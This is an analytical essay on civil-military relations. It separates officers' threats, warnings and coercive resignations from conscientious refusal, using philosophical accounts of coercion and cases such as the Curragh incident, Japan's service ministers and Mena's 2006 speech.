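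Whether a general's proposal counts as a threat should not depend entirely on what the government would like. The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who proposed to fire shirkers would be coercing them. Similarly, ministers would probably like generals to praise all their policies in public. A general who will do so only in return for a larger budget may be corrupt, but has not threatened them, because they had no right to the praise.

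In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer developed the leading account that uses a moralised baseline, which is how well off the recipient of a proposal ought to be. A proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than this baseline, often by violating a right. The threat coerces if the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in. The first test bears on the officers' conduct, while the second matters more for judging the ministers. A prime minister who gives in to a general's threat of bad publicity could reasonably have refused, but one with tanks outside the house perhaps could not.

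Under civilian supremacy, the armed forces owe the government their cooperation in carrying out lawful policies. Officers who make that cooperation conditional are therefore threatening to withhold something the government is already owed, even if they describe it as a bargain. Hirota's case is harder because Japan's constitution did not clearly establish this duty. The army objected to Yoshida, a liberal whom Hirota wanted as foreign minister, and its nominee for war minister would not serve until the cabinet list changed (pp. 146–147). This refusal was a threat if the army owed its service to the man the Emperor had asked to form a government, but not if it was free to choose which cabinets to join.

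Critics could fairly say that the moralised baseline does not settle the dispute, because people who disagree about what an army owes will also disagree about whether it has threatened anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains that Wertheimer himself accepted several baselines and chose between them according to what was at issue. When the issue is whether an army respects civilian supremacy, the relevant baseline is what civilian supremacy requires of the army. By that standard, the Japanese army coerced Hirota, and its legal power over the post was one of the constitution's flaws.

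An army can also disguise a threat as an offer. In David Zimmerman's example of a coercive offer, an employer on an island offers destitute people a job for a pittance. The job would improve their situation, but they are in that situation only because the employer stops anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the islanders could have had without this interference. An army is in much the same position as the employer if it has blocked the creation of an independent police force and then offers to protect the cabinet in exchange for control of foreign policy.

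### Two tests for separating threats from warnings

The baseline distinguishes threats from offers but not from warnings, since threats and warnings both describe something bad that will follow if the government goes ahead.

One test for telling a threat from a warning is whether the speaker controls the consequence. A general who says that supplies will not get through in winter is warning about the weather and the roads, but one who says that the army will close the ports is threatening something the army could choose not to do. The test is easy to apply because it does not usually require knowing anyone's motives.

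In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) used a different test. He wrote that people who make a threat say they will do what they "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the occasion arose (p. 123). Saying "I will call the police" to trespassers is usually a warning, because most householders would want to do that anyway, but saying "I will shoot" is a threat. The distinction matters to Schelling because the two statements become credible in different ways. Someone giving a warning only has to show what their incentives already are, while someone making a threat has to change their own incentives. Nobody will believe a person who threatens to blow up everyone in the room if the window isn't closed, unless that person has somehow given up the choice not to do it.

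The two tests usually agree, but they conflict when officers want to carry out the coup they announce. Officers might hate communism so much that they would gladly depose any cabinet that relied on communist votes, as some of the Greek officers of 1936 may have wanted to do. If they tell the prime minister this, their statement is a threat by the control test, because they could choose to stay in barracks, but a warning by Schelling's test, because they would want to revolt anyway.

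They can also differ over a general who has given the garrisons sealed orders to march if the cabinet signs a treaty, and who has no way to recall them. When the general informs the cabinet, the general no longer controls the consequence, so the statement counts as a warning if the control test is applied at that moment. Schelling wrote that when the commitment comes before the message, the message is "in effect" a warning, but he treated the commitment itself as the first act of threatening (p. 124). It therefore makes sense to apply the control test to the moment when the general gave the orders.

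Nozick's third condition concerns the speaker's reason for deciding on the consequence. The handout *Coercion* illustrates it with employers who announce that they will close if their workers vote for a union. An employer who would rather stay open but commits to closing to deter the vote is making a threat, as is one who does not care either way and makes the announcement as a deterrent. An employer who would prefer to close, and says so only to inform the workers, is giving a warning. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it in the hope of changing the vote. Nozick leaned towards calling this a warning, because making the union less attractive was not the employer's reason for choosing to close. Similarly, a teacher can tell a lazy student that he is going to fail, hoping to make him work, without threatening him.

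Sincerity, however, does not excuse officers who say they would depose a cabinet. The householder has a right to call the police, and the teacher has a duty to fail bad work, but the officers have a duty not to revolt. Schelling was classifying moves in a conflict, and his word "warning" does not imply that the speaker may do what the warning describes. Reserving the word for statements about consequences that the speaker is not creating to get compliance is useful. Even then, the officers' revolt is also a sanction, however much they would enjoy carrying it out, so their statement belongs at Finer's second level. Schelling's test is more helpful when the speaker has a right to do the act, as with many resignations.

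### The Supreme Court's test for employers

American labour law lets employers argue against a union but not threaten reprisals, so American courts often have to decide whether a prediction of harm is a threat. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co* (1969), one of the employers, Sinclair, had told its workers that its finances were precarious, that the "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike to get what it wanted, that a strike would probably shut the plant, and that they would find it hard to get other work. Sinclair defended these statements as free speech.

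The Court ruled against the employer, Sinclair. An employer may predict how a union will affect the business, but must base the prediction on objective facts and limit it to probable consequences "beyond his control". It may also report a decision already made to close if the workers unionise. If the employer implies that it might act on its own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, the statement is a threat of retaliation. A sincere belief in the prediction is not enough. Sinclair had no basis for assuming that the union would have to strike, because the union had not yet made any demands, and Sinclair admitted that it had no basis for blaming unions for other plant closures in the area.

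The Court also reasoned that workers, because they depend on their employer for a living, notice implications that a more disinterested listener might dismiss. It therefore approved of asking both what the speaker intended and what the listener understood.

Later that year, the First Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. C. J. Pearson Co., Respondent* (1969) distinguished two faults that *Gissel* had treated together. An employer makes a threat if it indicates that it would deliberately inflict unnecessary harm. If it says without evidence that harm outside its control is likely, the statement is improper but not a threat. A general who inflates the expected casualties of an unwelcome operation commits the second fault, and ministers should check the figures rather than prepare for a mutiny.

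Much of this applies to armies. Ministers can ask an officer for the facts behind a forecast, and ministers who depend on the army for their safety will hear implications in what officers tell them. The analogy is imperfect because a secure government can dismiss a general, while workers cannot dismiss their employer. The rule about decisions already made does not carry over at all. American law allows owners to close their businesses entirely, so they can announce a decision to close. Officers have no similar right to collectively stop serving the state, so a general who reports that the army has already decided not to defend the cabinet is reporting a mutiny.

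### Two public predictions

On 6 January 2006 Lieutenant General José Mena, who commanded the Spanish army's ground forces, gave a speech in Seville while politicians were negotiating a new statute of autonomy for Catalonia. He said that the constitution set limits on any such statute, and that if one went beyond them, which he called unthinkable at the time, it would be necessary to apply Article 8. That article gives the armed forces the mission of defending Spain's territorial integrity and constitutional order. The defence minister, José Bono, placed him under house arrest, and the cabinet dismissed him a week later.

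Mena presented this as a statement of what the law would require. But soldiers would have to bring about the consequence he described, which makes it a threat by the control test. It may have been a warning by Schelling's test, since Mena could have sincerely believed he would have a duty to act. It falls short of the standard in *Gissel* because the facts did not support his legal forecast. Article 97 of the same constitution puts the government in charge of defence, and the Constitutional Court, not the army, decides whether a statute is constitutional. Spain's parliament was entitled to pass a statute and have judges review it without involving soldiers.

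Mena's remarks were a threat, though a faint one. A serving commander who connects the army's mission to a particular bill while politicians are still deciding what to put in it is telling them what to leave out. Mena's best defence is that he only cited the constitution and described a remote possibility, which would be convincing if he had been lecturing on constitutional law.

In September 2015, soon after Labour elected Jeremy Corbyn as its leader, a serving British general spoke anonymously to the Sunday Times about what would happen if Corbyn became prime minister. Prospect's *The armed forces must serve any Prime Minister—even Jeremy Corbyn* (2015) recounts that the general predicted "mass resignations at all levels", which would effectively be a mutiny. He said the general staff would not allow a prime minister to jeopardise the country's security, and that people would use "whatever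 means possible, fair or foul" to prevent it.

The general phrased most of this as a prediction about other people. A journalist could have made the same prediction without threatening anyone, but the general belonged to the group whose behaviour he was predicting. He also approved of that behaviour, or at least gave no sign that he would try to stop it. The remarks do not quite fit Finer's definition, because there was no Corbyn government to receive them. They were aimed, if at anyone, at voters and the Labour Party, who were entitled to an army that would serve whoever won the election.

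Prospect thought a coup even less likely than a Corbyn victory. The threat of one therefore had very little credibility, though a coup would be so serious that the threat did not need much credibility to matter. Prospect was more concerned that such remarks, if they became normal, would weaken the taboo on soldiers in politics. Anonymity made matters worse in one respect, because nobody could discipline an unnamed general, as Bono could by dismissing Mena, or ask him for his evidence. But readers could not tell whether the general spoke for anyone but himself, which probably weakened the threat.

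### When the speaker can make a prediction come true

In March 1960 President Syngman Rhee of South Korea won a fourth term in a rigged election. Protests spread, and in April the police fired on crowds marching on his residence. Finer gives the toll as 115 dead and 777 wounded. General Song Yo Chan, the chief of the general staff, then told Rhee that the army would probably refuse to shoot if the students rioted again. Rhee did nothing. A few days later army tanks drove past protesters without interfering, and army loudspeakers announced support for new elections. A student delegation, protected by the army, went to see Rhee and obtained his resignation (p. 153).

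Song's statement looks like a model warning. He was describing what his troops would do, he said "probably", and Finer does not mention any demand. In the numerical example, this corresponds to lowering the chance that repression would succeed. A president considering whether to order soldiers to fire on a crowd needs to know that they might refuse. The statement was also a warning by Schelling's test if Song did not want to shoot students whatever Rhee decided.

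But Song headed the army, so his own orders and example would affect whether the soldiers fired. A commander's control over a consequence like this is a matter of degree. Suppose that a refusal by the troops to take part in the operation worth 11 would reduce its value by 30. If their general does everything proper to maintain discipline, the chance of a refusal is 0.1, and going ahead is worth 11 − 3 = 8. If the general does nothing, the chance is 0.5, and going ahead is worth 11 − 15 = −4. A general who intends to do nothing can truthfully tell the cabinet that there is an even chance of a refusal, and the cabinet will drop the operation.

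But only 0.1 of that 0.5 comes from the troops themselves, and the other 0.4 comes from the general's decision not to act. If the cabinet is entitled to the general's efforts, and the general is withholding them to change its mind, the 0.4 is a threat. So when officers forecast disobedience, ministers should ask how likely it would be if the officers did all they could to prevent it, and what the officers are doing now. An officer giving an honest warning should be able to answer both. Outsiders can also check the answers more easily than they can check motives, because orders and disciplinary measures usually leave some record.

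Predicting that troops will refuse orders can make them more likely to do so. A chief of staff who tells the cabinet in private that some units may disobey informs only the cabinet, but one who says so on the radio tells every soldier that others are likely to refuse and that the high command half expects it. That makes refusing safer. Song went to Rhee directly, whereas Mena and the British general made their statements where their subordinates could hear or read them. Privacy does not prove that a statement is a warning, since generals can also threaten in private. But an officer who wants to prevent a mutiny has a strong reason not to predict one in public.

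In *Gissel*, the U.S. Supreme Court expected employers to avoid misleading overstatements because they control the relationship with their workers and know it best. Officers have a similar advantage over ministers, so it is reasonable to expect them to show that the disobedience they forecast would not result from their own inaction. The standard should not be so demanding that generals keep quiet about unreliable troops. A president who orders soldiers to fire without knowing that they will refuse may lose control of the army altogether.

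It also matters whether the government is entitled to the officer's efforts. Rhee had stolen an election, and Song expected an order to shoot people protesting against it. By a moralised baseline like Wertheimer's, Rhee had no right to Song's help in making the troops willing to shoot, so Song was not threatening to take away anything Rhee was entitled to. His private statement was therefore a warning, even if he could have done more to make the army obey. The loudspeakers are harder to defend on these grounds, because the army was now backing a political demand against the president it served, rather than just declining to shoot.

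## Threats to resign

A general who threatens to resign, unlike one who threatens a coup, may only be threatening to do what any civil servant can lawfully do. Finer nevertheless classed the action of the Curragh officers, who chose to give up their careers, as blackmail, and the Japanese army brought down governments largely through resignations. If Finer was right, a threat to do something lawful can still be coercive.

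### The paradox of blackmail

Criminal law contains a simpler form of the same puzzle, which legal philosophers call the paradox of blackmail. A man who knows about his neighbour's affair may usually tell the neighbour's wife, and he may also ask the neighbour for money. But he commits a crime if he asks for money in return for keeping quiet.

In *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), the law professor James Lindgren argued that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. A man who pays to keep a secret from his wife does so because of what she might do if she knew, so the blackmailer profits from her grievance. Similarly, someone who demands money for not reporting a theft is selling the state's claim against the thief. A worker who threatens to quit unless his pay goes up is not a blackmailer, because he is bargaining with his own labour. Lindgren's account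 has more trouble with a photographer who threatens to publish embarrassing pictures that nobody else has any claim to see.

Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, argues that blackmail causes the victim emotional injury, as other criminal threats do. Disclosing the secret may hurt just as much, but Levy thinks it stays legal only because society values free speech more than freedom from that kind of injury. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, traces the hardest cases to a common intuition that people are to blame when their motive is to inflict harm, even if they reasonably believe the harm is the lesser evil. Westen thinks lawmakers misapply this intuition when they punish such cases.

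Lindgren's account applies fairly well to officers. A captain who will leave the army unless it posts her near her family is bargaining with her own labour. A chief of staff who will resign unless the cabinet drops a treaty is using more than his labour. The cabinet could replace him, but it may fear that the public will take his departure as proof that the treaty is dangerous, or that other officers will follow him. The public trusts him partly because of the office the state gave him, and the other officers owe their service to the state, not to him. It is worse still if he offers to stay and keep quiet about a flaw in the war plans in return for an extra division, because he is then bargaining with information that Parliament and the soldiers need.

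Emotional injury matters much less here, since ministers have to put up with a good deal of distress. Levy's reasoning about free speech does have a parallel. A state may let officers leave because it does not want to force people to serve against their consciences, which is a good reason, but it does not give an officer a right to demand something in return for staying. Westen's doubts about motive also apply, since a general who dislikes the minister and enjoys embarrassing him may still have an excellent reason to resign.

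The analogy with ordinary blackmail is limited because a blackmail victim stands to lose his own money or reputation, while ministers decide on behalf of voters, who may never learn that a general changed the decision. Officers also have a weaker right to leave than most workers do, and sometimes none. Even where they may leave freely, the baseline from the previous section still applies. The government has no right to hold a general who wants to go, but it is entitled to make policy without offering concessions to keep its generals.

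### Paget's question and the officers' answer

In early 1914 the Liberal government was close to passing a Home Rule bill, which would give Ireland its own parliament. Protestants in the northern province of Ulster had raised a volunteer force of about 100,000 men to resist it, with the support of the Conservative opposition and the sympathy of many army officers. Fourteen retired officers had already told the War Office that they must qualify their promise to serve if the army mobilised. J. E. B. Seely, the war secretary, later told the House of Commons that they had been told the Army Council, the board of ministers and generals that ran the army, could not accept qualified service (Hansard, 1914).

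On 14 March the War Office ordered Sir Arthur Paget, the commander in Ireland, to protect four arms depots in Ulster. Paget feared that moving troops there would itself cause a crisis. He went to London for two days of talks and came back without written orders.

*The Curragh Incident, March, 1914, causes and effects* (Cummins, 1974) reconstructs what followed, partly from accounts by two of the generals involved. On the morning of 20 March, Paget told his generals in Dublin that active operations against Ulster were about to begin and that the place would be "in a blaze by Saturday". He then announced terms he had obtained from Seely. Officers who lived in Ulster could "disappear" during the operations and return afterwards without damage to their careers. The army would dismiss any other officer unwilling to serve, rather than accept his resignation. Paget told the generals to put these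 alternatives to their officers and report back that evening.

Brigadier-General Hubert Gough commanded the 3rd Cavalry Brigade, most of which was at the Curragh, a camp near Dublin. He decided at once not to go. He told the available officers of one regiment, the 5th Lancers, that each man must decide for himself, and all but three said they would leave with him. After consulting the rest of the brigade, he wrote to Paget that all the officers would carry out the duty if it was to keep order and protect property, but that the officers he listed would "respectfully, and under protest, prefer to be dismissed" if it meant starting military operations against Ulster.

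Historians give different figures for how many officers this was. Gough's list, which Cummins reprints, has 17 of the 19 on duty in the 4th Hussars, 17 of 20 in the 5th Lancers, all 16 in the 16th Lancers, 6 of 13 in the horse artillery, and the only officer in each of two small engineer and signal units. That makes 58 of 70, or 60 of 72 with the two officers on the brigade staff. Five more claimed the exemption for Ulster residents.

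The other figures differ mostly because they count different groups. Mulvagh's *The Curragh Crisis, March 1914* gives sixty officers out of seventy, which includes the staff in the sixty but apparently not in the seventy. Paget's telegram to London, which a minister later read out in a debate recorded in Hansard, reported the brigadier and 57 others. History Ireland's *Countdown to 2016* has 57 out of 70, probably from the same telegram without the brigadier. Sixty is the best figure for those who preferred dismissal, because it comes from the brigade's own list. Totals above 70 fit the number of officers in the brigade better than the number who refused.

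Up to this point, the officers had a good defence. Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, told the Commons that Gough had not raised the question and had given the only answer his conscience allowed. Paget had demanded that the officers choose between two options, one of which was dismissal. They asked him to explain what the duty involved, but they did not ask the government to change its policy. Their answer looks like conscientious refusal, declining to take part in an act one judges unlawful or wrong without seeking anything further. They had not disobeyed an order either, since Paget had not yet given them one. Mulvagh therefore rejects the word "mutiny", though he thinks "conspiracy" might fit.

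Major-General Sir Charles Fergusson, who commanded the infantry division at the Curragh, also disliked the ultimatum, but he spent the next day going from unit to unit and urging his officers to stay. He talked round some who had chosen dismissal, and by the evening hardly any of his officers still intended to leave. He relied heavily on telling them that the orders had the King's approval, which annoyed the King, who had learned of the crisis from the newspapers. Still, the contrast counts against Gough, because it suggests that his example had a lot to do with the size of his list.

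### The written assurance

The War Office summoned Gough and two of his colonels to London, where the generals told him there had been a misunderstanding. On 23 March Field Marshal Sir John French, the professional head of the army, told him to return to his command as if nothing had happened. Gough refused to go back without an assurance that the army would not ask his officers again to enforce Home Rule on Ulster. French gave his word, but Gough wanted the assurance in writing.

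French took Gough to Seely, who said that no soldier could dictate to the government. French then suggested that Gough needed a document to keep the respect of his subordinates. According to Cummins, Gough wrote in his memoirs that he knew this was nonsense, but accepted it because it gave Seely a way out. Gough had also concluded that his position was strong. French had begged him to go back because otherwise the whole War Office would resign, and General Sir Douglas Haig warned French that every officer in the Aldershot command might leave if the government punished Gough.

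The cabinet approved a three-paragraph letter stating that soldiers had to obey lawful commands. Seely, who had been away seeing the King, thought this would not satisfy Gough. With the help of another minister, Lord Morley, he added two paragraphs stating that the government kept its right to use troops to maintain order, but had "no intention whatever" of using it to crush political opposition to Home Rule. Gough still found this ambiguous, so he wrote on a separate sheet of War Office paper that he understood it to mean that "the troops under our command" would not have to enforce the bill on Ulster. French wrote at the bottom that he read it the same way, and Gough took the papers back to Ireland.

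Two days later H. H. Asquith, the prime minister, repudiated the added paragraphs in the Commons. He distinguished the officers' answer of 20 March, about duties they thought were imminent, from their demand of 23 March, about a bill that had not yet become law. He thought it wrong to ask officers what they would do in circumstances that had not arisen, and even more wrong for officers to demand assurances about such circumstances. He said that allowing that claim would leave the government and the Commons "at the mercy of the Military and Navy". A new army order then banned both the questions and the requests for assurances.

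French resigned, as did Sir Spencer Ewart, the adjutant-general, who had also initialled the letter. In the debate of 30 March, also in Hansard, Asquith explained that the two men had no disagreement with the government over the army's duties but felt they had to resign because they had initialled the letter. Seely resigned too, saying he had never meant to bargain with officers about their terms of service but had appeared to do so. Asquith took over the War Office himself.

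Gough stayed in command and refused to hand back the document. In April one member of Parliament still insisted, in a debate recorded in Hansard, that the assurance was valid and the repudiation had been for show. He had a point about the practical result, because Lord Haldane, a senior minister, had told the House of Lords that nobody would issue orders for the coercion of Ulster, and Asquith let that statement stand.

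Bonar Law's defence does not work for 23 March. He argued that once the War Office had raised the question, Gough could not return without making his position clear. But Gough could have done that by repeating that he would refuse to fight Ulster and accepting dismissal. French had by then withdrawn the choice that Paget had offered, so Gough was no longer answering anyone's question. His note also covered all the troops under his command, including ordinary soldiers whom nobody had consulted and who could not leave. Gough was using the government's need for his cooperation as leverage to obtain more than his own non-participation. After Paget's performance he had reason to distrust his superiors and to want their promise in writing, but this did not entitle him to a promise about policy.

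French and Haig were already predicting a wave of resignations, so Gough did not have to threaten one himself. Sir Henry Wilson, the director of military operations, told Seely that the General Staff would resign if the government did not reinstate Gough. Wilson also drafted terms for the reinstatement, including a promise not to use the army to coerce Ulster, and passed information to Bonar Law throughout. He told his staff afterwards that the army had done what the opposition could not, and would probably bring down the government. Haig may have been giving an honest warning, but Wilson was helping to bring about the resignations he predicted.

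### Montgomery and the Army Council

British generals may have threatened to resign over conscription after the Second World War. In his *Memoirs* (1958), Field Marshal Montgomery, the head of the army from 1946 to 1948, claimed that the military members of the Army Council, led by him, had agreed to resign together if the government set National Service at less than eighteen months. Emanuel Shinwell, the war secretary at the time, denied it.

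The outcome is consistent with Montgomery's story. In December 1948 the government introduced a bill to raise full-time service from 12 to 18 months and cut reserve service from six years to four (Hansard, 1948). But ministers had other reasons for wanting more trained men, including the Soviet blockade of Berlin, which had begun in June. Neither witness was disinterested, since Montgomery liked to describe his own victories and a politician would not readily admit giving in to his generals.

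If Montgomery was right and a minister heard of the pact, it was blackmail in Finer's sense, with a specific demand and a specific sanction. If the generals only agreed among themselves, they were preparing a threat they had not yet made. They could not excuse the pact by calling length of service a professional question. They could judge how long it takes to train a soldier, but an extra six months of every young man's life was a matter for elected politicians. A minister had made this distinction a year earlier, when a member of Parliament complained about a speech by Montgomery in favour of conscription. The minister replied that the speech had not dealt with how long men should serve, which was for the government and Parliament to settle (Hansard, 1947).

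### Japan's service ministers

A resignation is a weak sanction if the government can appoint a replacement. In Japan the army could prevent that. An imperial ordinance of 1900 reserved the war and navy ministries for serving officers, and a serving general would not become war minister against the wishes of the army's leaders.

In 1912 the Japanese army wanted two new divisions for Korea. Prime Minister Saionji Kinmochi was cutting spending and refused. The war minister, General Uehara Yusaku, took his resignation directly to the Emperor, the army declined to supply a successor, and the cabinet fell. Uehara was allowed to resign and no general had a duty to replace him, so the army brought down a government over military spending without anyone disobeying an order.

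The navy tried the same tactic on the next prime minister, Katsura Taro, who overcame it by obtaining an imperial command that the navy minister stay. Public anger soon forced Katsura out, and in 1913 a new government opened both ministers' posts to officers who had left active service, though serving officers continued to fill them. The army therefore relied more on custom than on law when it vetted Hirota Koki's cabinet in March 1936. Two months later Hirota's government restored the old rule, officially to keep out retired generals linked to the mutiny in Tokyo that February.

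The rule soon helped bring down Hirota's cabinet. In January 1937 a member of parliament attacked the army's interference in politics, and General Terauchi Hisaichi, the war minister, demanded that the government dissolve parliament. The ministers from the political parties objected, Terauchi would not give way, and the cabinet resigned. The Emperor then asked Ugaki Kazushige, a retired general who had abolished four divisions as war minister in the 1920s, to form a government. The army told him that no suitable general would serve under him, and he gave up within days.

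Lindgren's idea of the borrowed chip fits these cases better than it fits the Curragh. Terauchi had a fair claim to withdraw his own labour. But the power to leave the post empty came from an ordinance meant to give the cabinet a competent minister, and the army used it to choose the cabinet. The simple remedy is to let the prime minister choose the minister freely. Asquith could become war secretary in an afternoon, and a Japanese prime minister with the same freedom could have accepted Uehara's resignation and replaced him.

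### Resignation in protest

In the United States, the argument is mostly about whether senior officers should resign over lawful policies they consider disastrous. Richard Kohn argued against it in *Always Salute, Never Resign*, published in 2009 during President Obama's review of strategy in Afghanistan, amid speculation that General Stanley McChrystal would quit if he did not get the troops he wanted. Feaver made a similar case in *Foreign Policy* in 2014.

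The objection to resigning in protest rests on the view that elected leaders have a right to be wrong. A general who resigns in protest is trying to punish the president for using that right. Presidents who expect this will choose generals who agree with them politically and keep the others out of sensitive discussions, and so get worse advice. Generals who resign also leave behind soldiers who cannot quit a war they dislike.

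Defenders reply that a general remains responsible for what he helps to do. General Harold Johnson, the army's chief of staff from 1964 to 1968, reportedly came to regret not resigning over the conduct of the Vietnam War. Many officers concluded from H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), a history of how the Joint Chiefs failed to confront President Johnson, that the chiefs should have resigned, although McMaster did not argue this. Don Snider, a retired colonel who taught at West Point, argued more cautiously in 2008 that dissent could be justified, depending on how grave the issue was, how closely it related to military expertise, what the dissenter sacrificed, when he spoke and whether his record made him credible.

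The defenders are right that an officer should not have to run a campaign he thinks will kill people for nothing. But this is an argument for resigning, and it does little to justify threatening to resign. An officer who resigns without first offering to stay in return for a concession has made no demand. If he then explains his reasons on television, he is engaging in advocacy rather than blackmail, though the advocacy may be improper for the reasons that Fissell and Brooks give.

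Feaver and Kohn's point about expectations is harder to answer. If generals regularly resigned over policy, a president would weigh the risk of resignations before every decision, even if no general mentioned it. A few resignations in a generation would probably not have this effect, but an agreed custom of resigning whenever the president rejected military advice certainly would, and it would give the chiefs something close to a veto.

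### Four features of a resignation

Whether a resignation is coercive might depend on whether officers act together, whether they act before the decision, whether they go public and whether they can be talked out of it. The table compares six cases, including that of General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, who requested early retirement in 1997 after losing confidence in his civilian superiors.

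| Case | Alone or together | Before or after the decision | Private or public | Open to bargaining or final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gough's brigade, 20 March 1914 | Together | Before any order | Private, soon leaked | Final, if the duty was to attack Ulster |
| Gough, 23 March 1914 | With two colonels | Before Home Rule became law | Private, soon leaked | Open |
| French and Ewart, 1914 | Together | After | Public | Final |
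| Army Council, 1948 (Montgomery's version) | Together | Before | Private | Open |
| Uehara, 1912 | Alone, with the army behind him | After | Public | Open, since the army wanted its divisions |
| Fogleman, 1997 | Alone | Before | No public protest | Final |

Officers are harder to replace when they resign together. Suppose a policy is worth 11 to the country, and each of ten senior officers has a 0.1 chance of resigning over it, independently of the others. The government can replace up to three of them, but losing four or more would do 120 worth of harm. The chance of that is about 0.013, so the policy is still worth about 11 − 1.5 = 9.5. Now suppose the officers make a pact, with a 0.1 chance that all ten leave and a 0.9 chance that all stay. Each officer is no more likely to resign than before, but the policy is now worth 11 − 12 = −1, which changes the government's decision.

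The number of officers does not by itself prove a pact. Sixty people can reach the same conclusion separately, especially when a general asks them all the same question on the same day. French and Ewart also left together, for the same honourable reason, and wanted nothing in return. There is stronger evidence of a pact if officers have promised one another to leave, or if some who would rather stay are going along with the rest.

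Timing is a weaker guide. Resignations before a decision look more suspicious because a threat only works while the government can still change course. But governments can also reverse decisions, as the Japanese army knew when it let Saionji's cabinet fall after the cabinet had refused the divisions. Leaving early can also be considerate. Fogleman asked to retire days before the defense secretary ruled on whether to punish an air force general over a bombing in Saudi Arabia, and later said he had not wanted his retirement to look like a protest against the ruling. An officer who knows he could not carry out a plan should usually tell the minister early, so the minister can find someone else to do it.

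A public resignation does more political damage than a quiet one, but it lets voters judge the officer's reasons. Gough and, if his story is true, Montgomery made their demands in private, where ministers could give in without admitting it. A quiet departure like Fogleman's is the least coercive. It is most coercive for a general to tell the minister privately that he will resign and explain why in public unless the policy changes.

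Whether the officer is open to bargaining matters most, but it can be hard to tell. Nearly everyone who resigns over a policy would have stayed under a different one, so that alone doesn't show that he is bargaining. An officer may also call his decision final as a bargaining tactic. Ministers can learn more by offering to excuse him from the operation. An officer who only wants to avoid taking part can accept a transfer, and the government can go ahead without him. If he refuses and will stay only if the government cancels the operation, he is trying to take the decision away from it.

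## Refusing orders and withholding defence

A general who objects to a policy can usually resign, but most soldiers who object to an order have to decide whether to obey it while still in uniform. Finer treats any threat of disobedience as unconstitutional "in any circumstances" (p. 141). By that standard, an officer who told ministers in advance that he would refuse an order would be blackmailing them. Yet under international law and many national codes, soldiers must refuse some orders and can be punished for obeying them.

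### Orders that soldiers must refuse

The rule is older than the Nuremberg trials. In June 1918 a German submarine sank a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*, and then fired on the survivors' lifeboats. Three years later a German court in Leipzig convicted two of the submarine's officers, who had acted on their captain's orders. The judges accepted that subordinates may normally assume an order is legal, but thought everyone knows it is illegal to kill defenceless people in lifeboats.

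In 1945 the Allies' charter for the Nuremberg tribunal ruled out superior orders as a defence, though judges could consider them in sentencing. The United Nations' International Law Commission restated the rule in 1950 as the fourth Nuremberg principle, which holds people responsible for crimes they commit under orders, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible". The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court is a little more lenient about war crimes. It excuses soldiers who had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, unless the order was manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

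While these rules deal with soldiers who obey, American military law also covers those who refuse. The Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, however, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and soldiers disobey at their own peril. The inference does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers who obeyed an unlawful order have a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley claimed to have been following orders in the My Lai massacre of 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. The appeal judges said that anyone of ordinary sense would know that an order to kill unresisting captives was illegal.

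| Order | Soldier who obeys | Soldier who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners | Has no defence based on the order | Does what the law requires |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Has a defence if he did not know | Commits no offence if a judge later agrees, but bears the risk of being wrong |
| Lawful but unwise | Commits no offence | Can go to prison |

A soldier's moral objection to a lawful order does not give him a legal right to refuse it. Captain Howard Levy, an army doctor, refused to train Special Forces medics during the Vietnam War and told soldiers at his base that they should refuse to fight. At his court-martial he argued that the training would contribute to war crimes, but the presiding legal officer found too little evidence for this. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Parker v. Levy* (1974). Ordinary soldiers also cannot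 usually justify refusal by arguing that the whole war is illegal, because at Nuremberg the crime of aggression applied to the leaders who planned it.

Finer's rule is therefore too broad and needs a small amendment, so that it bans only threats to disobey lawful orders. By the moralised baseline, a government is not entitled to have its soldiers commit crimes. An officer who says he will not shoot prisoners is not withholding anything he owes the government, and his promise to obey the law hardly breaches the constitution. The amended rule would still cover nearly every dispute between generals and ministers, because these are mostly about whether a lawful policy is wise.

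American law treats joint refusal as a separate and more serious crime. Under Article 94 of the code, soldiers who refuse "in concert" with anyone else to obey orders or do their duty commit mutiny if they intend to "usurp or override lawful military authority". The refusal need not be violent or planned in advance. A person acting alone can also commit mutiny by creating violence or a disturbance with the same intent. The maximum penalty is death. A platoon that jointly refuses to shoot prisoners does not meet this definition, because nobody has lawful authority to order the shooting.

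The legal definition of mutiny does not mention a demand. Troops who are sick of a war can commit mutiny without wanting anything from the government, and the Japanese generals who brought down cabinets did not commit it. The law therefore identifies a dangerous kind of disobedience, but it does not distinguish soldiers who are following their consciences from those who are bargaining.

### Conscience or leverage?

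Four questions help distinguish legitimate refusal from blackmail: whether the order is unlawful or only unwise, whether the refusal covers only the disputed act, whether those refusing would obey in return for a concession, and whether they want anything beyond not taking part.

A government is entitled to obedience only when its orders are lawful, so refusing an unlawful order takes nothing away from it. The scope of a refusal is evidence of its purpose. A pilot who refuses to bomb a village but flies every other mission is probably objecting to the bombing. One who stops flying altogether is withholding service the air force needs, which suggests that the aim may be to apply pressure.

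As with resignations, a soldier's willingness to return if the government cancelled the order or excused him from it is weak evidence of his motive. If higher pay or a new minister would also bring him back, he probably did not stay away out of conscience.

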